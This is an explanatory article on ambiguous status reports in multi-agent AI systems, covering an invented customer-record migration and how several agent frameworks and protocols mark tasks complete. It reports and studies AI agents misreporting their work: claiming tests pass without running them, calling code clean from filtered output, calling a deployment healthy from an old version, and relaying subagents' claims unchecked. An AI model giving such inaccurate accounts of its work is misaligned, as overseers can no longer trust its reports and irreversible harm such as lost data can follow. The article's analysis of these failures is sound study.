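# Ambiguous status reports in multi-agent AI systems: when "done" and "healthy" do not say how the agent knows

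## How agents that share work tell each other what is finished

An ambiguous status report is a message in which one AI agent tells another the status of a task or component, often in a single word such as "done" or "healthy", without saying how it knows. The sender may have looked at the result, inferred it, assumed it or heard it from another agent, and the receiver cannot tell which from the word alone. Agents that share a job act on these reports quickly, often with no person in between, so one agent can build on work that nobody finished.

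### Agents, orchestrators and subagents

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or change a database on its own. An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools and acting on the results. A tool is any function the model can request, such as a web search or a database query. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model).

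An agent's framework is the software that runs the agents, passes their messages and records their status. When the model needs a tool, it writes a request, and the framework runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. In the loop that Anthropic documents for developers, this repeats until the model produces output with no tool call, and that text becomes the answer. Other companies' frameworks work similarly. GitHub says that the model decides when to stop in its Copilot command-line tool, and the framework Strands Agents returns the model's final message once the model ends its turn.

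In a worked example in Anthropic's documentation, an agent has to repair a fault in some login code. It reads the source file and the tests, edits the source file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then reports, "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." Here, anyone can match the report to a test run one turn earlier. But the model wrote the report as it writes any other text. The framework did not derive it from the test output, and the model could have written it without running the tests. To check whether the tests were run, a reader needs the trace, which is the record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results.

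Developers use several agents for larger jobs. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* defines such a system as several model instances that run with separate conversation contexts and are coordinated by code. Usually an orchestrator, which can be an agent or a program, hands out subtasks and collects the results. Each subagent receives one subtask and returns a report. (Developers also call the orchestrator the "lead agent", "main agent" or "parent".) Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with this arrangement of orchestrator and subagents for most uses. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, uses it. The main agent writes and edits code itself and sends out subagents to search a large codebase or look into separate questions.

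Subagents can have their own subagents. In Claude Code, Anthropic allows three layers below the main conversation by default, so the report the main conversation receives may already be a summary of other reports.

### Why a subagent returns a report and not its trace

A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. Engineers call this text the context and measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As the context grows, models recall what is in it less accurately. Anthropic describes this effect, known as context rot, as common to all models but milder in some. A trace is mostly bulky material such as search results, logs and whole files, so an orchestrator that read every subagent's trace would fill its context with text it needs once or never.

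A subagent may spend tens of thousands of tokens on its subtask and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The code samples in Anthropic's guide to multi-agent systems include an even shorter report. A customer support agent has to diagnose a technical fault and needs some facts about an order whose history runs to more than 2,000 tokens. A separate lookup agent reads the full history and returns one line with the order's status and purchase date, 50 to 100 tokens in all. This lets the support agent concentrate on the fault, but it can't tell from that line which entry in the history the status came from or how old the entry was.

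Sending the orchestrator a long trace also costs more money. Providers generally charge by the token, and each turn sends the accumulated context to the model again, so the trace would add to the price of every later turn. Multi-agent systems are already expensive. In Anthropic's testing, they typically used several times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, and some of the extra tokens went to summarizing results for the next agent.

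When several agents work in parallel, the main agent has more reports to read. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that starts several subagents at once. Each subagent searches a different aspect of a question in its own context and sends back only what seems most important. Anthropic's engineers regard this compression as the purpose of the design. Claude Code lets up to 20 subagents run at once by default, and Anthropic warns that detailed results from many subagents can use up much of the main conversation's context. Developers who run into that limit have good reason to ask for shorter reports.

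These are sound reasons, and for most subtasks nobody needs the trace. But condensing removes mostly tool output, which a reader would need to judge whether "done" is true.

### One handoff, step by step

A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input. Claude Code is a convenient example because its documentation is so detailed.

An orchestrator assigns work to a subagent by writing it a prompt. According to *Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's manual for developers who build agents with its software, this prompt is the only content the orchestrator itself passes to the subagent. The subagent also loads its standing instructions, its tool definitions and usually the project's instruction files, but it does not receive the orchestrator's conversation or earlier tool results. The prompt therefore has to include anything the subagent needs to know about the purpose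 of the task.

Short instructions can make a report of "finished" ambiguous. An early version of Anthropic's research system let the lead agent give instructions as brief as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Each could have reported its task as finished based on its own interpretation of the instructions.

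The subagent then uses tools to run commands and read files, trying again when something fails, and all of the results stay in its own context. If the work goes on long enough, that context fills up too. Claude Code then compacts it by having the model summarize the conversation so far and continue from the summary, without most of the old tool output. So after a long run, a subagent may write its report from a summary of its earlier work rather than from the results themselves.

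The subagent sends only its final message back to the orchestrator, as its report. Before the orchestrator reads it, Anthropic's software scans the text for passages that imitate system messages or mention permission settings, to defend against instructions the subagent may have picked up from a web page or a file. The scan flags such passages or makes them harmless, but never removes or rewords the subagent's text. It does not compare the report with the trace, so a final message of "all files converted" reaches the orchestrator whether or not the trace supports it.

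When a subagent reports back, the orchestrator can accept the result and move on, or start another subagent to fill a gap. With most types of subagent, it can also resume the one that just finished, with its full history, and ask it a question. Claude Code also keeps the subagent's trace in a separate file, for 30 days by default. The evidence behind a report therefore usually exists, but it isn't included in the report. The orchestrator has no reason to look for it unless it suspects a problem, and a report of "done" gives it little reason to suspect one.

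Last, the next agent starts. For jobs in several stages, Anthropic describes a chain in which each subagent returns its results to the orchestrator, which "then passes relevant context to the next subagent". The second subagent sees only what the orchestrator chose to write, not the first one's trace and not necessarily its report. The tool output has therefore been condensed twice before it reaches the agent that relies on it, and more stages mean more condensing. Anthropic notes in its guide to coordination patterns that critical details often disappear after several handoffs between subagents through the orchestrator.

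Some systems let the next agent start without a written message. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature, off by default, in which longer-lived agents share a task list. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and an agent can't claim a pending task until every task it depends on is completed. When an agent completes a task, Claude Code unblocks the tasks that depend on it. Another agent can then pick up the next task because one field on the list changed, even if the agent whose work it builds on never wrote to it.

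One exception is a type of Claude Code subagent called a fork, which starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far, although it too returns only its final result. Another is the group of systems that Anthropic calls "shared state", in which agents write their findings to a common store and read one another's entries directly, without an orchestrator between them. An agent with access to the same files or database as its predecessor can also inspect them directly. If it doesn't, it has only the report or the orchestrator's version of it.

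How much this matters depends on the job. In a research task, a report with too little detail may leave the reader without a fact or two, but in a sequence of actions, the next agent changes something in the world based on what the report led it to believe. Anthropic advises against dividing successive phases of the same work between agents because the phases share too much context. Claude Code offers chains of subagents for jobs with several steps, but its documentation likewise advises developers to keep the work in the main conversation when its phases share a lot of context.

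### An invented example: the customer migration

The following case is invented, but the job in it is ordinary. Anthropic gives a "database-migration" subagent as an example of a specialist that a developer might define.

A company wants to move 10,000 customer records from an old database table to a new one. An orchestrator divides the work among three subagents. Agent A is to copy the records, Agent B is to delete the old table once the copy is complete, and Agent C is to check whether the service that uses the records still works.

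Agent A runs a copy command that stops without an error after 9,400 records. The cause could be as simple as a row limit left in a script. A's final message to the orchestrator is "migration done".

The orchestrator receives only those two words, without the trace behind them. The copy was the only condition for the next step, so the orchestrator tells agent B that the migration is done and assigns it to delete the old table. B has the tools and permission to do this, and nothing in its prompt gives it a reason to hesitate. It deletes the table and correctly reports that the table is gone.

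Agent C then sends a request to the service. The new table exists and holds records for most customers, so the service responds, and C reports "healthy".

The orchestrator has received three favourable reports, and it tells the user that the migration succeeded. But the records of 600 customers are in neither table. Before B's step, anyone could have found the missing records by comparing the old table with the new one. That comparison is no longer possible, and the loss may go unnoticed until one of the 600 tries to log in.

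No agent in this story meant to deceive. A's command did end, and the service did respond to C. What did A and C know when they wrote their reports, and what did B, and later the orchestrator, assume they knew?

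## What "done" leaves unsaid: observed, inferred, assumed or relayed

When agent A in the invented migration wrote "migration done", it knew that its copy command had ended. The orchestrator took this to mean that all 10,000 records had arrived, which A had never checked. A's report left out the basis of the claim, meaning how A came to it.

### Four kinds of basis

A reporter can come to a claim in four ways:

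- It observed the state, which means that it looked at the very thing it describes, at a stated time. If A counts the rows in the new table at 14:05 and gets 10,000, it has observed that the table held 10,000 rows at 14:05.
- It inferred the state from something else it observed. A sees the copy command end without an error and concludes that the rows are there.
- It assumed the state, with no evidence from this task. A takes it for granted that the new table stores accented names correctly, because such tables usually do.
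- It relayed the state, repeating another agent's claim without checking it. The orchestrator tells the user that the migration succeeded because A, B and C reported success.

Current models are known to relay other agents' claims. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

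Each claim in a report has its own basis, so one report can mix observed, inferred, assumed and relayed claims. One basis can also depend on another. If the orchestrator concludes from A's message that the old table is safe to delete, its conclusion is an inference based only on what A reported, so it deserves no more trust than A's message.

Papers with other purposes classify claims differently. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), which deals with agents' long-term memory, distinguishes observations, attributed reports and hypotheses, but has no separate category for inferences. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) labels the links between an agent's evidence and its claims according to whether the software logged the link, the agent declared it, or a person or model worked it out afterwards. The survey calls this last kind "inferred", meaning inferred by the analyst rather than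 by the agent. An agent deciding whether to act needs inferences to be kept separate from assumptions, because an inference comes with evidence that someone can examine.

### Five things "done" can mean

In the migration, "done" could mean any of these:

1. A sent the copy command.
2. The command ended without an error.
3. The new table exists.
4. All 10,000 records are in the new table.
5. The company has what it wanted from the migration, for instance that every customer can log in and the old table can go.

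A observed that it sent the command and that the command ended without an error. It could safely infer that the table exists, since the command had somewhere to write. It also inferred that all 10,000 records were there, which was wrong this time. A's prompt may not have mentioned the company's purpose, so if "done" was supposed to cover that, A assumed it.

The faulty inference depended on the unstated premise that a copy command will end with an error if it leaves rows behind. That is usually true, but a row limit in a script made it false. The receiver could have questioned the premise if it had known that A had only seen the command end, but it could not tell this from the word "done".

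In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected conversations in which a developer challenged an agent's report and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request (the proposed change that the developer wanted updated) tracked a branch in a contributor's own copy. The merge, tests and push had all happened, but the pull request had not been updated. Another agent ran a linter, a program that scans code for mistakes, and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". From the remaining line, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", it reported "All clean." That line showed that the linter had run but not that the files were free of errors,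 and a later check found a formatting error.

Of the 339 disputed claims that Yang and colleagues could classify, 56 treated a real edit or intermediate check as proof of some further effect. These claims are weak inferences, and a report that says only "done" does not show what they were inferred from.

A talk for developers published by AI Engineer calls "done" "a bundle of claims" and describes levels of completion: the producer claims the work is complete, then a reviewer finds no obvious problem, then someone verifies the evidence. Those levels describe who has checked the work, whereas the five meanings above describe what is true of it, and a report can leave both unclear.

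### Time and scope

A bare "done" also omits the time at which the reporter looked and the scope of the claim. If the company's website keeps adding customers to the old table while A copies it, a count that was correct at 14:05 may be wrong by 14:10, when B deletes the table. *Stored Is Not Supported* attaches a type, a time and a scope to every claim.

The scope of a claim is the records, program version and conditions it covers. If A compares 100 copied records with the originals and they match, it has observed that those 100 are correct and inferred that the other 9,900 are. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that had to add a dropdown menu to a web page. It updated one form, the code compiled, and it reported "All changes are in place." That was accurate for the form it had changed, but the same page had separate controls for adding and editing entries, and those still used plain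 text boxes.

Scope errors can come from matching good evidence to the wrong claim. *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* (2026), a study of software tests that run across several devices, requires testers to establish which requirement an observation belongs to before deciding what it proves. A controlled experiment compared three procedures on the same records, with the same rule for passing. The procedure without explicit matching of observations to requirements produced 160 false passes. Supplying the matching cut that to five, and the study's full procedure produced none. Most of the false passes therefore came from crediting evidence to the wrong requirement, an error that a one-word "pass" would not reveal.

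### Hard cases

Suppose an agent runs its tests on one build of a program, sees them all pass, changes a line and then reports "tests pass". It observed the result for the old build and inferred it for the new one. Yang and colleagues found a live case in which an agent pushed a fix and reported that the production system was "deployed and healthy", although the health result named an older version of the code. When the agent checked later, the old process was still running and the new build had not started. The agent may well have thought it was looking at the new version, but the basis of a report depends on what the reporter actually looked at.

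The definition of observing includes a stated time because an observed state can change. If an agent counts the rows in a table at 14:00, "the table held 10,000 rows at 14:00" is still an observed claim an hour or a year later. But "the table holds 10,000 rows" is by then an inference, since it also depends on the premise that nothing has changed the table since the count. That premise is safe for an archive but not for a queue of incoming orders.

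Tool output is harder to classify when it is itself a report. Everything an agent observes reaches it as text from a tool, so a workable test for observation is whether the tool examined the state when the agent called it. A row count passes because the database counts the rows at the time of the call. A tool that returns a status field another agent filled in earlier does not pass, and neither does a subagent called as a tool. In both cases the caller has observed a message, and if it repeats the content, it is relaying. Exit codes, the numbers by which programs signal success or failure, fall between these cases because they are good evidence of how the program ended but only indirect evidence of what it left behind.

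An agent's statement of how it knows something is also a claim. *PCM* (2026), which proposes messages that carry cryptographic proof of their claims, points out that a tool result reported by the agent's own process is only the agent's word. If A writes "I counted 10,000 rows", the orchestrator learns what basis A claims to have, but it has not seen the count. A stated basis is still more useful than a missing one because someone can test it against the trace.

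The last hard case is a claim that the reporter assumed and that happens to be true. Say A's command copied all 10,000 records, and A declared success out of habit without reading the output. The claim is true, but its basis is still assumption, because basis describes how A arrived at the claim. Yang and colleagues likewise hold that a gap in the support for a claim does not by itself make the claim false. A's report does no harm this time, but an agent that reports success out of habit will send the same message when a copy fails.

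One of their borderline examples shows when inference is good enough. An agent reported that an installation command had generated a particular file, but it never checked for the file afterwards. The file had been absent before, the command had succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. The researchers accepted the claim as supported, while the automatic detector they had built flagged it because the agent hadn't looked directly. The researchers seem right, because requiring observation for every claim would reject many sound ones.

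### Ambiguity and its neighbours

Several other failures produce a misleading "done", and people easily confuse them with ambiguity. All of the examples below are variations on the migration.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The receiver can't tell what the claim covers or how the reporter knows | A copies all 10,000 records and writes "migration done" |
| Error | The work is wrong, whatever the report says | A copies 9,400 records and writes "9,400 of 10,000 copied" |
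| False success | The actual end state contradicts a claim of success | A writes "all 10,000 records are in the new table", which holds 9,400 |
| Overclaim | The agent reports work that its own trace shows it did not do | A writes "I compared both tables", and its trace contains no comparison |
| Omission | The agent leaves out something the receiver needed | A sees a warning about a row limit and doesn't mention it |
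| Hallucination | The agent states something that neither its input nor the facts support | A writes that the copy command checks its own row counts, which it does not |
| Lying | The agent asserts what it takes to be false so that the receiver will believe it | A counts 9,400 rows and writes "all 10,000 copied" to get its work accepted |

A message can fit more than one category. A's original message, "migration done" after 9,400 records, is ambiguous. It is also a false success if "done" means every record arrived. It isn't an overclaim, because A did run the copy.

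An agent can also overclaim when its task has succeeded. Under Smyth and colleagues' definition, identifying an overclaim doesn't require inferring intent or knowing whether the task succeeded. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an agent that reported "All tests pass" when none of the twelve actions in its log had run a test. The only commands it had executed were text searches through the test files. The code may have worked, but the report was still an overclaim. Smyth and colleagues also distinguish overclaims from hallucinations, which are checked against the input or general knowledge. Overclaims are checked against the agent's own tool records, which the agent already had in its context.

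A report can be faithful even when the work fell short, if it discloses the shortfall. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares two yes-or-no judgments, whether the trace supports completion and whether the report claims it. It calls a report unfaithful when the report claims completion that the trace doesn't support. If an agent can't open a required file and reconstructs its contents from the web, its report is still faithful as long as it clearly says so. The paper treats unfaithfulness as a mismatch between the report and the trace, and explicitly not as evidence of intentional deception.

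That caution is sensible, because readers often can't settle even simpler questions from the text of a report. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked ten announcements in which an agent on their own platform said it had fixed a fault in a named file. In two cases the fix was in the code, but in a different file. The agent might have changed the wrong file, or changed the right one and written the wrong name in the announcement. The code was consistent with both. Ten claims on one platform, checked by the people who ran it, are weak evidence of how common this is, but they show that a receiver can catch a discrepancy and still not know whether the work or the message was at fault.

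### Why a listener fills the gap

People who hear "it's done" do not normally wonder whether the speaker checked. The philosopher H. P. Grice's explanation was that conversation rests on a principle of cooperation, from which several maxims follow. The maxim of quality includes "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence," as worded in *Grice's System*, a course handout. Listeners assume that speakers follow the maxims and work out what they must have meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* defines implicature as the act of meaning or suggesting one thing by saying another.

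A wrote that the migration was done, and nothing suggests that A was being uncooperative. A cooperative speaker would not write this without adequate evidence, so a reader can infer that A had it. What evidence is adequate depends on the purpose of the exchange, which here was to decide whether to delete the old table. Each step is reasonable, but it leads the reader to conclude wrongly that A had made sure the records were safe.

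Some philosophers would give the orchestrator even more licence. Van Elswyk holds that assertions express or require knowledge, and lists Timothy Williamson and Keith DeRose among the many others who tie assertion to knowledge rather than mere belief. In his lecture notes *Modes of Assertion*, von Fintel (2003) adds a rule to Grice's: "Base what you say on the strongest evidence available to you." A could have counted the rows, so a listener who expects speakers to follow this rule will assume that A did.

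Grice's other maxims conflict here. A speaker should be as informative as the exchange requires and avoid ambiguity, but should also be brief. An orchestrator that asks for short reports favors brevity over the other two.

About a quarter of the world's languages have evidentials, grammatical markers that show how the speaker came by the information. In Cuzco Quechua, a language of Peru, "it is raining" takes one ending if the speaker sees the rain, another if someone told her and a third if she is guessing. Eastern Pomo, from California, has separate endings for what the speaker witnessed directly, what she felt or heard, what she worked out from signs and what she knows from hearsay. Tuyuca, spoken in Colombia, also has a form for what the speaker assumes. Thomas Willett's 1988 classification, reproduced by the linguist Martina Faller, divides sources of information into attested, inferred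 and reported. Inferences can be from results or from reasoning, and reports can be second-hand or third-hand. With the Tuyuca form for assumptions added, these categories nearly match the four kinds of basis for a status report: observed, inferred, assumed and relayed.

Evidentials can't be fully ranked by reliability. Direct evidence ranks highest, but in Cuzco Quechua neither hearsay nor conjecture is stronger than the other. Agents' reports can't be fully ranked by source type either. A relayed claim based on an actual row count is more reliable than an agent's own inference from an exit code.

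Southern Aymara, another Andean language, has a marker that comes close to the bare "done". Martínez Vera (2024), in *Direct evidentiality and discourse in Southern Aymara*, analyses two markers for speakers who have the best possible grounds for what they say, and one of the two is silent. A sentence with no audible marker can therefore signal the best evidence. This works in a language where speakers with weaker evidence use a different marker. English has no such requirement, so an agent can write "done" after a row count, a guess or a message from another agent, and the listener takes it as a sign of good evidence in each case.

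All of this linguistic work is about people. Models learn from text that people wrote, so a receiving model could plausibly interpret a bare claim just as generously, but none of the work tests this.

### The argument and its weak points

The case that ambiguous reports cause harm has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The right next step depends on the basis of the claim.
2. The message omits the basis.
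3. The receiver can't recover it cheaply.
4. So some receivers will take the wrong next step.

Many next steps do little harm whatever the basis for the claim. If B's job had been to draft an announcement about the new table, a false "done" would have wasted a few minutes. Whether B should check first depends on the chance that the claim is wrong (p), the loss from acting on a wrong claim (L), and the effort of checking (c), with L and c measured in the same units. If a check reliably catches the fault, it is worthwhile whenever p is greater than c divided by L. Suppose, with invented figures, that observed claims are wrong 0.1 percent of the time and inferred claims 5 percent. If c is 1 and L is 100, the threshold is 1 percent, so B should act on an observed claim but check an inferred one. If L is only 5, the threshold rises to 20 percent, and B should act on either claim without checking.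 If L is 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.01 percent, and B should check both.

The objection holds for minor, reversible steps and, less obviously, for steps where a mistake would be catastrophic. Before deleting the only other copy of 10,000 customer records, B should count the rows even if A reports that it has already counted them. The basis of a report therefore determines whether B should check only for steps between these extremes. In the catastrophic case, it still helps B choose what to check. If B knows that A saw only an exit code, B knows to count the rows.

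A critic of the second premise can reply that context often supplies what the message leaves out. If an agent's only tool is a row counter, its "done" almost certainly rests on a row count. Longer reports also contain clues. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such reports convey. A model answered 4,799 questions about what had happened in 37 programming tasks, once from the agent's accumulated reports and once from the full record of its work. The reports were enough to answer 52.0 percent of the questions, and the full record 92.7 percent. The questions covered failures, progress, risks and decisions, not specifically the basis for the agent's claims, so the result bears on this premise only indirectly. Still, those reports averaged over 6,000 characters, and a two-word message can hardly convey more.

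The same study explains why clues often aren't enough. Two human annotators estimated that more than half of the unrecovered information concerned things the reports had mentioned, but without enough detail to answer the question. Adding a bare mention of an event to a report brought no detectable improvement, while adding evidence about it did. Context therefore weakens the premise for agents with narrow jobs and few tools, but the premise holds for an agent like A, which can run any command.

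The claim that the receiver can't recover the basis is the weakest of the three, because the trace usually exists and the receiver can often ask. Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested both. A reader with everything that had appeared on the agent's terminal answered 73.6 percent of the questions, but had to read nearly four times as much text as the reports contained. A copy of the agent with its context intact answered 93.6 percent correctly. A short question to A, such as "did you count the rows?", takes little effort and would probably have saved the 600 customers.

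But the receiver has to think to ask, and it needs access to the reporter. B can't question A if the two communicate only through the orchestrator, and A may no longer have the details if the framework has since compacted its context. *From Agent Traces to Trust* notes that software can log what an agent did, but that judging which evidence supports which claim takes judgment. Even with the records, Yang and colleagues had to leave 56 of 395 disputed claims unresolved because the records did not establish the relevant state of the work. Recovering the basis for a report is therefore easy for a receiver that suspects a problem, has access and has one claim to check, but hard for an orchestrator with dozens of reports and no idea which to doubt.

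One could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion. A receiver could avoid being misled by ambiguous reports if it treated every claim as assumed and checked whatever mattered to its next step. This is the right policy for irreversible steps. Applied to every step, it loses much of the benefit of delegating, because each agent repeats part of the previous agent's work. A related complaint in the AI Engineer talk is that agents can create more work than people have time to verify. It can also be too late to check a claim, as it was with A's once the old table was gone.

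The conclusion holds only in a limited form. Receivers will go wrong when a step has serious consequences but is not so obviously dangerous that they check anyway, the context doesn't show the basis for the report, and nothing prompts them to ask. How often that happens depends on the receiver and on how often completion claims are wrong, which researchers have measured. An agent can stop and ask, but a program that starts the next task when a status field changes will do so whatever the basis for the report, unless its developer has built in a check.

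## How orchestration frameworks decide that a task is done

Every framework needs a rule for when a task counts as finished, such as when an agent's message contains a certain phrase, a function returns or a field changes. The next step starts when that condition is met. How reliable the "done" status is depends on who sets it and on what evidence. A receiver can compensate for a weak rule only if it can see that evidence.

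### FIPA's "inform-done"

Software agents exchanged status reports long before language models could write them. Around 2000, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, published standards for such messages. In its request protocol (FIPA, 2002), an agent that receives a request either refuses or agrees. If it agrees, it must later send one of three messages. "Failure" means that the attempt failed, "inform-done" reports only that the agent completed the request, and "inform-result" also delivers the results.

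Both success messages are forms of "inform", which FIPA (2002) defines in a companion library of message types. For a sender i, a receiver j and a statement φ, the definition has two parts:

- Precondition: B<sub>i</sub>φ ∧ ¬B<sub>i</sub>(Bif<sub>j</sub>φ ∨ Uif<sub>j</sub>φ)
- Intended effect: B<sub>j</sub>φ

B<sub>i</sub>φ means that i believes φ. The rest of the precondition means that i does not think j already believes φ or its negation (Bif), or leans towards either (Uif). The intended effect is that j comes to believe φ.

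Agent A in the invented migration met this standard because it believed that the migration was done and had no reason to think that the orchestrator already knew. The precondition does not cover how A came to believe this, so "inform-done" is equally correct whether A counted the rows or only glanced at an exit code.

Under FIPA's definition, the receiver of an "inform" message is entitled to believe that the sender believes the statement and wants the receiver to believe it too. Whether the receiver adopts the belief depends on its trust in the sender's "sincerity and reliability". This is sound advice, but it directs the receiver to the sender's general record rather than to the basis for the particular claim.

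A FIPA "failure" message has a place for the reason, although the sender may fill it with a trivial value. "Inform-done" has no corresponding place for evidence. The standard also has a "propagate" message for passing other messages along a chain of agents. Each forwarding agent replaces the sender's name on the embedded message with its own. FIPA designed this mainly for requests to brokers, but if the embedded message is an "inform", a relayed claim looks to the last agent in the chain like a first-hand claim by its neighbour.

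An agent with an explicit store of beliefs can test FIPA's precondition before it sends a message. A language model has no such store for a framework to consult, so current frameworks use rules about text and program flow to decide that a task is done.

### Stop phrases in AutoGen and AG2

AutoGen, which Microsoft released in 2023, organises a job as a conversation between agents, so it needs a rule for ending the conversation. In version 0.2, an assistant agent's default instructions are to reply "TERMINATE" when everything is done. The other agent compares each incoming message with that word and stops replying when it matches. AG2, a separate project that grew out of version 0.2 in late 2024, kept this design.

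The model marks the task as done by writing "TERMINATE", and the framework checks only for that word. Under the default instructions, the model should also verify its answer and include evidence if possible, but the framework ends the conversation whether or not the model has done either.

By default, a message ends the conversation only if it consists of the word "TERMINATE" alone. Developers often loosen this test to accept the word at the end of a message or anywhere in it, because models tend to attach it to a longer answer. In version 0.2, however, the receiving agent checks for the word before it runs any code in the message. If a model writes a script and puts "TERMINATE" underneath, the looser test ends the conversation without running the script. In the migration, A would have written a copy command and declared the job over without moving any records.

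AutoGen 0.4, released in January 2025, lets developers combine conditions that end a run when a given phrase appears or when the run reaches a limit on messages, tokens or time. The result includes all the messages and a stop reason, so the calling program can distinguish a run in which an agent declared success from one that hit its message limit, if the developer has written code to read that field. The other agents on the team receive only each agent's closing message, while the record of its tool calls goes to the calling program. By default, however, an assistant that has just called a tool sends the other agents the tool's output itself, unless the developer asks it to write a comment instead. In October 2025 Microsoft moved new development to a successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, and put AutoGen into maintenance.

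### Task outputs in CrewAI and end nodes in LangGraph

In CrewAI, the developer gives each task a description and an expected output. The assigned agent works in a loop until the model produces a final answer, which CrewAI stores as the task's output. The agent on the next task receives the text of earlier outputs as context. The expected output is part of the prompt, but CrewAI doesn't check the answer against it unless the developer adds a guardrail, which is a function or model call that accepts or rejects the output.

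CrewAI also limits how many iterations an agent can run, with a default of 20 in the 2025 documentation. At the limit, the framework prompts the model to stop using tools and give the best final answer it can. That answer becomes the task's output, just as an ordinary one would. If A ran out of iterations after copying 9,400 records, the next agent would have no sign of this unless A's answer mentioned it.

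LangGraph leaves more to the developer, who defines the job as a graph. Its nodes are steps, its edges determine which step comes next, and all steps read and write a shared set of fields called the state. A run normally finishes when it reaches a special end node. The developer writes the rule that leads there and can make it as strict as they like, for instance by comparing two row counts held in the state.

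The usual rule for a single agent is much weaker. As in the basic agent loop, the graph goes to the tool node if the model's last message requests a tool, and otherwise it goes to the end. When the ready-made agent in LangGraph's 2025 releases runs short of steps, it writes "Sorry, need more steps to process this request." and then reaches the end node normally. A person reading that message would understand that the task is unfinished, but a program that checks only whether the graph has ended would count it as done.

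The developer chooses what to keep in the state, and any later node can read tool results stored there. But by default, LangGraph's add-on library for supervisor agents adds only a worker's last message to the shared history. Developers can include the worker's full history instead, which uses more context.

### Subagents and task lists in Claude Code

In Claude Code, the agent that did the work sets the status. A subagent does this by ending its turn, and a team member does it by marking its own task as completed on the shared list.

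Anthropic's guide to these teams warns that agents sometimes forget to mark a finished task, which leaves every dependent task blocked. The lead agent may also decide that the team has finished while tasks are still open, in which case the guide advises the user to tell it to keep going. This second error is harder to notice because it looks like success instead of causing a visible delay.

Other systems have stopping rules that don't rely on the worker reporting that it is done. In the designs that Anthropic calls shared state, a run may end at a time limit, when several cycles have produced nothing new, or when a designated agent decides that the shared store holds a good enough answer. Only the last rule requires an agent to judge the answer. A run can reach its time limit before the agents have answered the question, and they may stop finding anything new either because they have answered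 it or because they are stuck.

Anthropic also describes a loop in which one agent produces work and another accepts or rejects it. The worker doesn't set its own status here, but the status can still rest on just as little evidence. Anthropic's engineers say that a verifier whose only criterion is whether the output is good will approve whatever it receives. The loop also needs a maximum number of rounds, and one fallback they suggest when it reaches that limit is to return the best attempt with caveats. If a later summary drops the caveats, the receiver may not know that the verifier never accepted the work.

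### Completed tasks in the Agent2Agent protocol

Frameworks run agents that one developer has assembled. A protocol lets agents from different organisations work together, so the receiver may know nothing about the sender except what the protocol delivers. Google published the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, in April 2025. According to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026), version 1.0 froze on 12 March 2026, and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation that August.

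In A2A, the client (the agent that delegates) can't see the remote agent's tools, memory, model or plan. It sees a public description of the agent, a task ID and the states that the task passes through. Four of the nine possible states are final: completed, failed, canceled and rejected. No state indicates that work is partly done, or finished but unchecked.

In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, "completed" means that a task "has finished successfully". A status consists of a required state, plus a message and a timestamp. The timestamp records when the agent set the status, not when anyone last checked the work. A task can also carry artifacts (its outputs), a message history and free-form metadata. Any of these could hold evidence for the status, but the definitions don't require it.

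A sample program in Ghumare's guide reports that it is working, calls the agent and waits for the call to return. It then sends whatever text came back as an artifact and, without checking that text, sets the state to completed with the message "Done!". The status therefore shows only that the call returned. If the agent had answered "I could not open the database", the client would have received that sentence as the task's output and "completed" as its status. The sample is a greeting program for beginners, and a developer could easily add a test before the last step, but developers copy samples and may not add one.

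Under A2A, a client that doubts the result of a task in a final state has to start a new task to ask about it, because sending a message to the old one causes an error. The client can cite the old task's ID in its message, but the protocol doesn't guarantee that the remote agent still has the details. This makes it harder to ask the kind of short question that would probably have saved the 600 customers' records.

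Some clients receive even less information. During a long job, the remote agent can notify the client of changes by calling a web address. The example notice in Ghumare's guide contains the task number, a number for the wider conversation and the state "completed". The client has to fetch the outputs separately, so if it starts the next step as soon as the notice arrives, it acts on the state alone.

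### Completed errors in the Model Context Protocol

A2A covers delegation to another agent, while the Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers an agent's use of tools. If a tool request itself breaks down, for example because the message is malformed, the agent receives a protocol error. If the tool runs but reports that it could not do what the agent requested, it returns a normal result with the flag "isError" set to true.

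For long-running work, MCP also has tasks, which a client checks at intervals. Under Model Context Protocol (2025), the client should keep checking until the task is completed, failed or cancelled, or until the server needs input. For the current tasks extension, the Model Context Protocol documentation defines "completed" to include tool calls that returned a result with isError set to true, and uses "failed" for protocol errors. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, presents this as a clearer separation of tool errors and protocol errors in the version dated 28 July 2026.

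Suppose A's copy tool runs as an MCP task, stops at 9,400 records and reports the shortfall with isError set to true. The task's status is "completed". In the protocol's C# library, *Class CompletedTaskResult* describes such a task as one that "has completed successfully", but also notes that the result may carry the error flag.

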